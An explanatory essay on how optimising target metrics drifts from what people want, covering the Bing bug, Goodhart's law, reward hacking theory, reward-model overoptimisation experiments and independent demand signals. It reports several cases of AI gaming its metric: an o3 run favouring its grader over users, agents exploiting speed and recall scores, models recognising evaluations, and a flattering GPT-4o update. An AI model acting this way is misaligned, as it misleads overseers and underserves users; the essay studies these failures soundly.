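# Detecting when automated systems optimise their metrics instead of real demand

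## What it means for a metric to part from demand

Many automated systems are designed to raise a metric. A recommender picks the videos that add most to watch time, an ad bidder buys the placements that add most to recorded sales, and a support bot steers conversations so that more tickets are marked "resolved". Designers choose these metrics to stand for what viewers, shoppers or callers want, which is harder to record. The metric often tracks what people want for a while. Detecting misaligned optimisation means noticing when the metric keeps rising but people are served no better than before, or worse. "Misaligned" describes the effect of the optimisation and does not imply that the software has any intent.

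### The Bing ranking bug

A bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, produced an unusually clear example. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test, a trial that splits users at random between the current version of a product and a changed one. The bug made the changed version show very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged its progress by its share of all searches and by revenue, so the ‌faulty version looked like a large improvement on the measures that mattered most to them.

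When the search results were bad, people who did not find an answer typed another query, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more revenue for a time while losing customers to competitors. They add that Microsoft would degrade its results on purpose if short-term measurements lined up with its long-term goals.

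This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A *target metric* is the number that people train, tune or select an automated system to raise, here queries and revenue per user. *Demand* is what the people served want or need from the system, whether or not anyone records it. For a search engine, that is mostly a quick answer. Demand that goes unrecorded because nothing could meet it, as when a shopper finds an empty shelf, is *censored demand*. The users who kept the working version of Bing were a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group from which the experimenters withhold a system or a change to it. The rises of 10% and 30% are *incremental effects*, meaning the outcome with the change minus the outcome that would have occurred without it. The experiment measured these effects correctly, but its metrics did not track demand.

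A *demand signal* is any observation that carries information about demand. Kohavi and colleagues find one for search by taking the query count apart:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session here ends after 30 minutes without activity. Random assignment fixes the number of users on each side of a test, so the test cannot measure a change in that number. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. The goal is to increase sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often.

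The *gap* is a difference between the target metric and an independent signal of demand, or a weakening of the relation between them. A signal is *independent* if neither the system nor the people evaluated by the metric can move it directly, though it may still correlate with the metric. Sessions per user is somewhat independent, since a bad ranking cannot easily make a person return the next day. It becomes less independent once a company also uses it to pick winners in experiments, as Bing does. The published account of the bug gives no figure for sessions per user. The evidence of a gap is that Microsoft's engineers could see how bad the results were, but most gaps are harder to detect.

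*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for high values of its target metric, through training, selection or repeated tuning. Nobody at Bing was trying to make search worse, and no algorithm had searched for bad rankings, but a company that ran hundreds of ranking experiments and kept whichever ones raised queries and revenue would have kept the one at Bing. Something close to that actually happened at Amazon. Linden (2012), who worked there, recalls pop-up ads that won their A/B tests on short-term revenue and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' long-term happiness and, with it, revenue. He gives no figures.

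A jump in revenue alone does not show that the metric has parted from demand. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a later textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes another experiment at Bing in which revenue rose dramatically and the measures of user experience did not significantly degrade. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring user experience as well as revenue.

### Three things called demand

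The Bing case is simpler than most because nobody wants bad search results, in any sense of "want". In other cases, people use "demand" to mean what users click or ask for now, what they pay for or return to, or what they endorse on reflection, and these can conflict.

Recommenders mostly learn from clicks, views and watch time, on the assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what people want, need or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls that assumption imperfect, because behaviour in high-volume settings disproportionately reflects fast, reactive responses. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host infers that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The same inference would have been fine for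 salad, but the guest was hoping that someone would take the chips away.

One model gives each item on a platform one value for a user's impulsive self and another for their forward-looking self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The forward-looking self gets to decide only when the item does not appeal to the impulsive self. A long session may therefore mean that the content was worth staying for or that the user seldom got to decide, and session length alone is not enough to tell which. The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so this ambiguity can arise without greed.

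A metric can agree with demand on average and still conflict with it for one kind of content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Users' stated preferences also favoured it overall, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, users rated the algorithm's picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones.

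Paying for a product or returning to it takes more thought than a click, but may still not show real demand. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,000 US college students said how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks. They knew that some of them would later receive a real offer at a random price, and only if their answers implied that they would accept it. TikTok users wanted $55 on average, which looks like healthy demand, but they would also have paid an average of $24 to have every participant at their university, themselves included, switch TikTok off for those four weeks. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6.

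A student can consistently hold both positions. They may value an account chiefly because everyone else has one, and fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for staying. Neither answer need be impulsive, since the two questions offered different alternatives. The full paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), finds that the platforms leave students better off on the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, but worse off when the effects on non-users are included. These results come from college students and may not apply to everyone. The answers also depend on the question. When asked in terms of money, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, yet only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without it.

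Endorsement on reflection depends on when a person's preferences are taken, even though it seems the best sense of real demand. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a person still supports the course that events took, judging by the preferences they hold at a chosen end time T. Using the preferences expressed during the interaction is no more neutral, since that favours what the person wants in the moment. Later preferences are also harder to rely on if the system helped to form them. For example, a person who has spent a year on a feed may approve of it partly because that year changed their preferences.

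Choosing one sense of demand is a decision about values as well as measurement. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they count the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Someone else might hold that a tired person who wants an hour of silly videos is entitled to them. Stated preferences have drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisan hostility fell, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Whether that makes the feed better depends on what one thinks a feed is for. A team choosing a sense of demand does better to write down its choice before it sees which one makes the product look best.

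### Gaming, error and a changed world

A system can fail people without any misaligned optimisation. If a recommender predicts that someone will watch a film to the end and the person stops after ten minutes, that is ordinary prediction error. The error shows up in the target metric, and more data or a better model will usually reduce it. *Metric gaming* is raising the target metric, intentionally or not, by means that do not serve demand. The metric then looks good, and better prediction can make the problem worse, because a system that predicts more accurately what increases queries will find the bad rankings sooner. The Bing bug counts as gaming in this sense even though nobody planned it.

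A change in the world is a separate cause of error. A grocery forecasting system that learned local shopping habits before the town's main employer closed will misjudge demand for a while afterwards, however well its engineers tuned it. Its target metric may have been a good stand-in for demand under the old conditions.

Goodhart's law, the best-known law in this area, came out of an attempt to separate the effects of control from those of a changing economy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. In *Goodhart’s law* (reposted 2018), Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 gave reason to expect some weakening, but that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the very measures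 the banks had chosen as targets. This led him to remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Comparing measures that were targets with measures that were not is valuable because the shocks hit the whole economy. The comparison is imperfect, since a measure chosen for its excellent record probably owed some of that record to luck and would have become less reliable anyway. Goodhart himself calls the law a throwaway line based on limited observation.

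Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on audit in British universities. It is blunter than Goodhart's original and much broader, because he described a tendency in statistical relations and her sentence covers any measure.

The psychologist Donald Campbell published his own version in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a form of which he had presented in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Unlike Goodhart's remark, it covers damage to the activity as well as to the number.

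Some US police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Campbell (reprinted 2011) relays the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's account of officers who did not record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the crime. This was hard to detect because there was no independent record of complaints. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, many he had not committed. In employment offices that rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. A support bot that drops difficult callers would produce the same pattern without any motive.

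Campbell takes this evidence seriously but calls it "predominantly anecdotal". The three formulations are best read as warnings. None of them gives the conditions under which a measure fails, which Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, and others study with formal models. Nor do they deal directly with people's habit of treating a measure as if it were the thing it stands for, which management researchers call *surrogation*.

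### Why checks before release do not settle the matter

A careful team could compare its target metric with a demand signal before launch, but the result would apply only to the system as it was then, the people in the trial and the period the trial covered. That period may be too short to reveal harm, since Amazon needed months to show the harm from its pop-ups. Tuning also continues after release, and further optimisation may break a relation that held at launch.

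A test that decides whether a product ships is itself a target. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance while the test ran. AI models can recognise a test without anyone writing software for that purpose. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

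The evidence therefore has to come largely from use, and the methods for collecting it are new. Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after three workshops in 2025, which drew on more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and a review of 87 papers. They describe best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology for monitoring AI systems after deployment as "nascent". The *Issues* essay fairly paraphrases this as "underdeveloped". The report collects what practitioners and researchers say, mostly about generative AI. It does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it.

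Several of the difficulties it lists concern observing demand. Reliable labels for the correct output are often late, expensive or never available. Usage logs don't show conclusively what a user intended. One participant warned that pop-up surveys tend to get no answer, or answers only from unhappy people. Participants also named Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as obstacles.

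The report sorts monitoring into six categories. One of them, functionality, covers whether a system continues to work as intended. A recommender built to raise watch time could pass that check by raising it, even while its viewers grew steadily more fed up. How people experience a system falls under another category, human factors, which took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature. Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign that researchers have underexplored it.

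## How optimising a metric separates it from what people want

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws state that a measure tends to fail once people act on it, but they do not explain how. The mechanism matters for detecting the failure because some mechanisms only make a system look better than it is, while others make it serve people worse than before.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a metric can separate it from the goal. In the paper's basic setting, someone has a goal they cannot act on directly, so they keep only the options that score above a threshold on some metric. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. The paper's examples concern wind speeds, school tests and the like, so the cases about demand below are hypothetical.

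*Regressional* failure comes from noise in the metric. Suppose a video service promotes the hundred new videos with the most first-day watch time. Some ranked high because viewers liked them, while others were lucky, perhaps because a popular account linked to them. Selecting for high scores also selects for luck, so the hundred will please viewers less than their watch time suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this variant is unavoidable, because any inexact metric contains some error.

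*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes a metric beyond the range in which anyone has checked that it tracks what people want. Among viewing sessions of ten minutes to an hour, longer ones may well go with happier viewers. But a recommender tuned hard on session length will start to produce five-hour sessions, which were almost absent from the old data. The relation between session length and satisfaction may have been curved all along and only looked straight over the short range. Or it may change at some point, for instance because many five-hour sessions belong to people who have fallen asleep.

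*Causal* failure happens when someone tries to improve an outcome by raising a metric that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. Suppose shoppers who save items to a wish list come back more often, because people who like the shop do both. If the shop's software starts adding items to wish lists, the lists grow but shoppers don't come back more often. The correlation in the old data was real, so more data of the same kind would only have confirmed it.

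*Adversarial* failure requires other people with goals of their own. For example, when a marketplace ranks sellers by review score, some buy fake reviews. Similarly, the police officers in Campbell's account delayed recording complaints until they had solved the crime. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the reward itself prompts the behaviour, after a story (possibly untrue) that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

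The four often occur together. For example, a seller's fake reviews also push scores into a range where they no longer mean what they used to.

### Selecting on noise

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let G be how well an item serves people and M its score on the target metric, both expressed as deviations from their averages. Suppose that

M = G + noise

where G and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Because the noise has nothing to do with G, the covariance of G and M is just var(G). The variance of M is var(G) + var(noise). The best straight-line prediction of G from M has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of M. For normal variables, what remains after fitting that line is independent of M, so the line also gives the exact average of G at each score:

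E[G given M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

If the noise has the same variance as the true value, the fraction is one half. An item that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 1.5 and expected noise of 1.5. If the noise has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value of that item is only 0.75.

A team that takes scores at face value will, on average, overestimate the items it picks, and by more points the higher they score. An item that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, while one that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. Because expected true value still rises with the score, the top-scoring item is still the best choice available. This mechanism therefore explains why results fall short of their scores, but not why optimising a metric would cause harm.

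In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that if the metric differed from the true value only by normally distributed noise, the true value could never fall while the metric rose. In their experiments on language models it did fall, so either the noise was not normally distributed or another mechanism was at work.

### How the size of rare errors matters

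El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the equation M = G + error but allow the error to follow other distributions. They select an ever smaller top fraction by M and work out what happens to G. The result depends heavily on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Huge errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution but merely rare under a power law, where an error ten times as large is less likely by only a fixed factor.

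When a metric's errors are normally distributed, its correlation with the goal among the top scorers falls towards zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If the errors have a tenth of the goal's spread, then by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula the correlation stays strong until someone selects more narrowly than one option in 10²¹.

If errors follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier, the average true value of the items that pass the threshold eventually levels off. When true values lie between 0 and 1 and errors average 0.1, it levels off at about 0.9. Once the threshold is high enough, raising it further no longer changes the mix of good and bad items that pass, so further optimisation neither helps nor does damage.

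When errors follow a power law and the true value is bounded, stricter selection first raises the average true value and then returns it to its level without selection. An extremely high score almost certainly comes from an extremely large error, which any item can have, good or bad. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plotted example, the errors have only 1/256 of the true value's spread, so the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.99999. Their rule of thumb for this case is that selection may start to backfire once the fraction selected is about as small as the ratio of the errors' spread to the true value's. That threshold is the top 14% for a correlation of 0.99 and roughly the top half for 0.9.

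Those thresholds do not apply everywhere. When the true value also follows a power law, with a somewhat lighter tail than the errors, the problem starts much further up the ranking. In one plotted case with the same 1/256 ratio, it starts at around one item in four million. When the true value has the heavier tail, the metric becomes more reliable at the top. A sales ranking would behave this way if people loved a few products far more than the rest.

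Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possibilities into four regimes:

| Regime | What happens as pressure rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Metric and true value stay correlated, and true value approaches its maximum | True value has a heavier tail than the errors |
| Benign | Correlation among top scorers fades to zero, but true value still approaches its maximum | Both are normal |
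| Weak | True value stays below its maximum | Bounded true value, exponential errors |
| Strong | True value falls to its minimum | The largest errors go to the worst items |

The 2024 paper uses "strong" more loosely, for any case in which the correlation among top scorers turns negative. Power-law errors with a bounded true value are strong by that definition but weak by the later one, because true value only returns to its average. Because the benign regime exists, a fading correlation among top scorers does not by itself show that people are worse off.

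Selection can do worse than picking at random only if the errors depend on the true value. This can happen when people produce the items. The publisher of a dull article has the most to gain from an exaggerated headline, so clicks may overstate the value of the worst articles most, and selecting on clicks then favours bad articles. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which average true value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, selection lowers average true value from 1 towards 0. A lighter tail makes this fall faster, the reverse of the usual pattern, so predicting the effect of selection requires knowing which items get the large errors as well as knowing the tail.

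El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to like what they have already seen. The candidate algorithms differ only in how sharply they adjust to the user's feedback. The test used to choose among them models the user's real taste correctly but underestimates how strongly past recommendations influence it. Across 100,000 candidates, test score and true score had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate reached a true score of 56,539, while the one with the highest test score reached 986, less than 2% of that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence about real recommenders. The drop is so large largely because their satisfaction formula gives enormous rewards for near-perfect matches. But the simulation does show that a small mistake about feedback can lead a test to select a poor algorithm, even when its scores correlate well with the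 true ones.

### Whether a metric can be safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigate when a metric can be simpler than the real goal without ever rising as the real outcome gets worse. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions. The *true reward* represents what the designer wants, and the *proxy* is the target metric, which the system actually receives as its reward. The paper calls the two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

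"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses a cleaning robot to illustrate when a proxy can be hacked. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

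The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not, but other systems can also choose their actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that for such a system, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward behaves like a flat, tilted surface over the space of policies. Unless two surfaces tilt in exactly the same direction, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other, and a system that can adjust its probabilities in every direction can make that change.

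The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also requires a set of policies with some "volume", meaning that small adjustments in every direction are possible. A recommender that adjusts the probability of every possible pick has such a set. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, because they have volume too. It does not apply to a finite list of policies, for which there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward but never misleads. For a grocer choosing among twelve reordering rules, such a proxy exists, but the metric the grocer uses is not guaranteed to be one.

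Skalse and colleagues rule out a guarantee of safety based on the metric alone, but they do not predict harm. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only disagreement with the true goal is a tiny one over two terrible policies. It also counts as hackable if a policy with a low proxy score has an excellent true result, though a system optimising the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

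Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way closer to what a team would recognise as failure. They compare a policy with a reference policy (which they call the base policy), such as the behaviour of human drivers or the previous version of a product. A metric counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that metric earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

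One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. When cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times, so speed is a reasonable metric. But a system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps never reached the motorway. Drivers rarely stop on on-ramps, so the data behind the original correlation contained almost nothing about the effects of doing so. The system found this strategy by searching, and the result is an example of extremal failure.

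The definition suits products that replace an earlier version, because the earlier version provides both the old correlation and the standard to beat. A team can also track whether that correlation holds after each round of tuning. But the definition does not count a new recommender as hacking if it serves people slightly better than a poor predecessor, even if nearly all of the rise in its metric reflects no benefit to them.

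### Experiments on language models

Companies train chat assistants partly with a *reward model*, a second neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score becomes the assistant's target metric. Measuring how far that score drifts from people's real preferences would take a very large number of human judgements, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3-type language model against the smaller models and treated the gold model's score as the true one.

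They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved the model from its starting point they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score, counted from the starting model's average, followed two curves:

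best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall, while the small model's score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Going twice the ideal distance therefore removes the entire gain, and going further gives users worse answers than the untuned model did. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the ideal distance.

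Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it against a new run up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score and reduced the later decline. The researchers were surprised that a larger language model did not over-optimise more. They attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which the reward model scores kinds of answer that were absent from its training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher would keep doing so well past the point where length helps. They did not expect to see adversarial failure, because the models of the time were too weak for it.

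The main limitation of the design is that the gold model, which stands in for human judgement, is itself only a metric, so the experiment does not capture any difference between its scores and what people want. Later work by Laidlaw and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They used a similar set-up, with a large reward model as the true reward, but decided not to train a language model directly on it because they found that it could also be hacked under enough optimisation pressure. In real use, people could therefore become worse off earlier than the gold score indicates.

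Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of feedback affects the result. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the system has to pick the best of many options using pairwise comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as

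√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons (not the metric, as above) and K is the KL divergence, their measure of pressure. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is well below log M, the team is leaving improvements unused. If it goes above, the extra pressure has no information behind it and the system starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Because a logarithm grows very slowly, 500 times as much feedback raises the ceiling by only about 40%, going by the formula alone. The experiments fit the formula well. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. A logarithm without the square root did almost as well there, so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of steeply diminishing returns. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.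 But the gold standard is still a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

None of these experiments examines whether a model comes to act on what it knows about its grader. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. The later the version, the more its behaviour followed the grader.

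This result differs in kind from a reward model misjudging long answers. If training strengthens a general tendency to do whatever earns a good grade, a system can still exploit the next flaw in the metric after one is corrected. This resembles adversarial failure, except that the optimised system itself is working around the metric. The evidence covers one training run, and the researchers had to instil the conflicting beliefs artificially, so it does not show how often a released assistant favours its grader over its users. It is still a reason to keep some evidence of demand entirely out of the grading. Even user approval can become a grade, as it did before OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

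### Is failure unavoidable?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion, arguing that general-purpose AI systems will fail in this way unless someone limits how hard developers optimise them. A trained model never satisfies its objective exactly, because its capacity, its data and the search for good settings are all limited, and the objective never captures everything its developers want. Under strong optimisation these discrepancies can become harmful, as the work on tails shows, and nobody can know the relevant tail in advance. The paper concludes that the strong regime is a plausible default and that developers cannot locate the breaking point before they reach it.

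The claim that every metric is imperfect is hard to dispute, but the argument from there to the strong regime is much weaker, because not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no evidence that it is heavy. Maier and colleagues also argue that human preferences have many dimensions that a metric leaves out, and that the discrepancy can grow along any of them. This argument is persuasive for an assistant that can write code, send messages and spend money, but much less so for software that only decides how many crates of milk to order.

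People who can't predict a breaking point may still be able to notice it. A grocer who sees complaints rising while the ordering software reports record performance can go back to last month's settings. Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about highly capable systems that resist correction, where people may notice the problem too late. Their argument for a limit is stronger for those systems than for most of the systems that recommend, bid or reorder today.

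Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the case for pessimism mathematically. They consider a system that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. "Catastrophic" in their sense means falling below a chosen threshold, which can be no higher than what an untrained system would achieve. They then calculate the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to avoid this:

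information ≥ (1 / p) × D

p is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If p is very small, the designer has to specify a huge number of acceptable outcomes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome could take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

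How worrying the formula's result is depends on the numbers used. If p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the benchmark for pursuing an arbitrary objective is 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. A lower bound this small does not show that a safe objective is out of reach, though it does not prove that an objective is safe either.

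The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. Human preferences often violate this assumption, since someone who enjoys one detective series will probably enjoy another. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of equally good outcomes and argue that generalising from one outcome to similar ones is unlikely to help enough, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

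In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information about preferences a designer can convey, optimising some proxy with some level of pressure will make the system perform better than it did before training. The only condition is that the equally good starting policies sometimes differ in how well they really perform. The proof shows that a suitable level of pressure exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

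Laidlaw and colleagues come closer to a usable rule, by limiting how far the system can move away from its reference policy. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1 / r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The gains in proxy and true reward are both in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the mix of situations and actions has shifted from that policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a shift of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain takes a shift of 4, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees any improvement. The bound also gives no guarantee if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never did.

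This was tried in several simulations, with a penalty added for moving away from the reference policy. The table gives the true reward in each case, and higher is better.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy, no restraint | Proxy, best restraint | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
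| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

In every row, optimising the proxy without restraint did worse than leaving the reference policy alone, while optimising it with restraint did better. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a misspecified metric must lead to harm. However, restraint limited the improvement to about 85% of what training on the true reward achieved in traffic and insulin dosing, and to about a fifth in the pandemic simulation.

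The type of penalty also mattered. Developers of chat assistants usually penalise the model for departing from a reference policy in the actions it chooses at each step. In insulin dosing, this did not beat the reference policy, because giving slightly less insulin each time added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the situations the system brought about worked much better. Similarly, a recommender could change each pick only slightly and still, over a year, change most of what a person watches.

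The results in the table also rely on information that an operator would not have. Laidlaw and colleagues tried many strengths of restraint and reported the one with the highest true reward, which they could calculate in each simulation. An operator of a real recommender or support bot cannot calculate the true reward, and one who picked the strength with the highest target metric would tend to pick too little restraint. The operator has to choose the strength using a demand signal that the system does not control.

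## Choosing signals of demand that the system does not control

Anyone checking a recommender, a support bot or an ordering system needs evidence of demand other than the metric the system optimises. Companies usually have many other sources, such as ratings, refund records, call logs and stock counts, but the system can influence many of these too.

### What makes a signal independent

Whether a signal is independent depends on who produces it, who can alter or suppress it, and when it arrives. For example, a support bot's target metric might be the share of tickets marked "resolved". The bot writes that label, so it isn't evidence that the customer's problem was solved. A satisfaction question at the end of the chat is somewhat better because the customer answers it, but the bot may decide when a chat has ended. If the answers count in its tuning, it could learn to ask only after chats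 that went well. A log of customers who phone about the same problem within a week is better still, because the phone system writes the log, the bot can't edit it, and the calls come after the bot has closed the ticket. The bot could still reduce the number of calls by not giving out the phone number, so someone should check for that.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) argues for this kind of separation in systems that write software. Jarmak once scored coding agents on how much of the relevant material in a repository they returned, but withdrew the rule after a day because an agent could get a perfect score by returning the entire repository. The replacement also penalises irrelevant material, but that only changes which tricks raise the score. Since any metric worth optimising has some such weakness, Jarmak wants further signals separated from it by control point, ownership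 or time.

A control point is a place where someone can change what counts as success. In Jarmak's review pipeline, the rules for judging a proposed code change come from the existing version of the code, so a proposal can't weaken them. Ownership matters because people can distort a signal as easily as software can, so a grocer might have auditors, rather than the team that runs the ordering software, count the stock on its shelves. Separation in time means waiting for something that happens after the system has acted, such as a cancellation three months later.

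A useful signal can correlate with the target metric, and Jarmak considers this often desirable. If a support bot really solves problems, repeat calls should fall as resolved tickets rise. A signal unrelated to the metric may be measuring something irrelevant. It is also a mistake to count several measures as independent because they have different names. Three AI graders trained on similar data may all give high scores to the same fault, so their agreement adds little evidence.

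Jarmak advises against averaging several signals into one score because the average becomes a new target, and its weights determine which failures the system can offset with gains elsewhere. If the share of resolved tickets rises from 70% to 80% while the share of satisfied customers falls from 70% to 64%, the average still rises from 70% to 72%. Jarmak would instead use the signals for different purposes. A few hard rules can veto a change, outcome measures estimate whether it helped in real use, and diagnostic scores help explain what happened but don't affect the decision. A noisy veto will also block useful changes.

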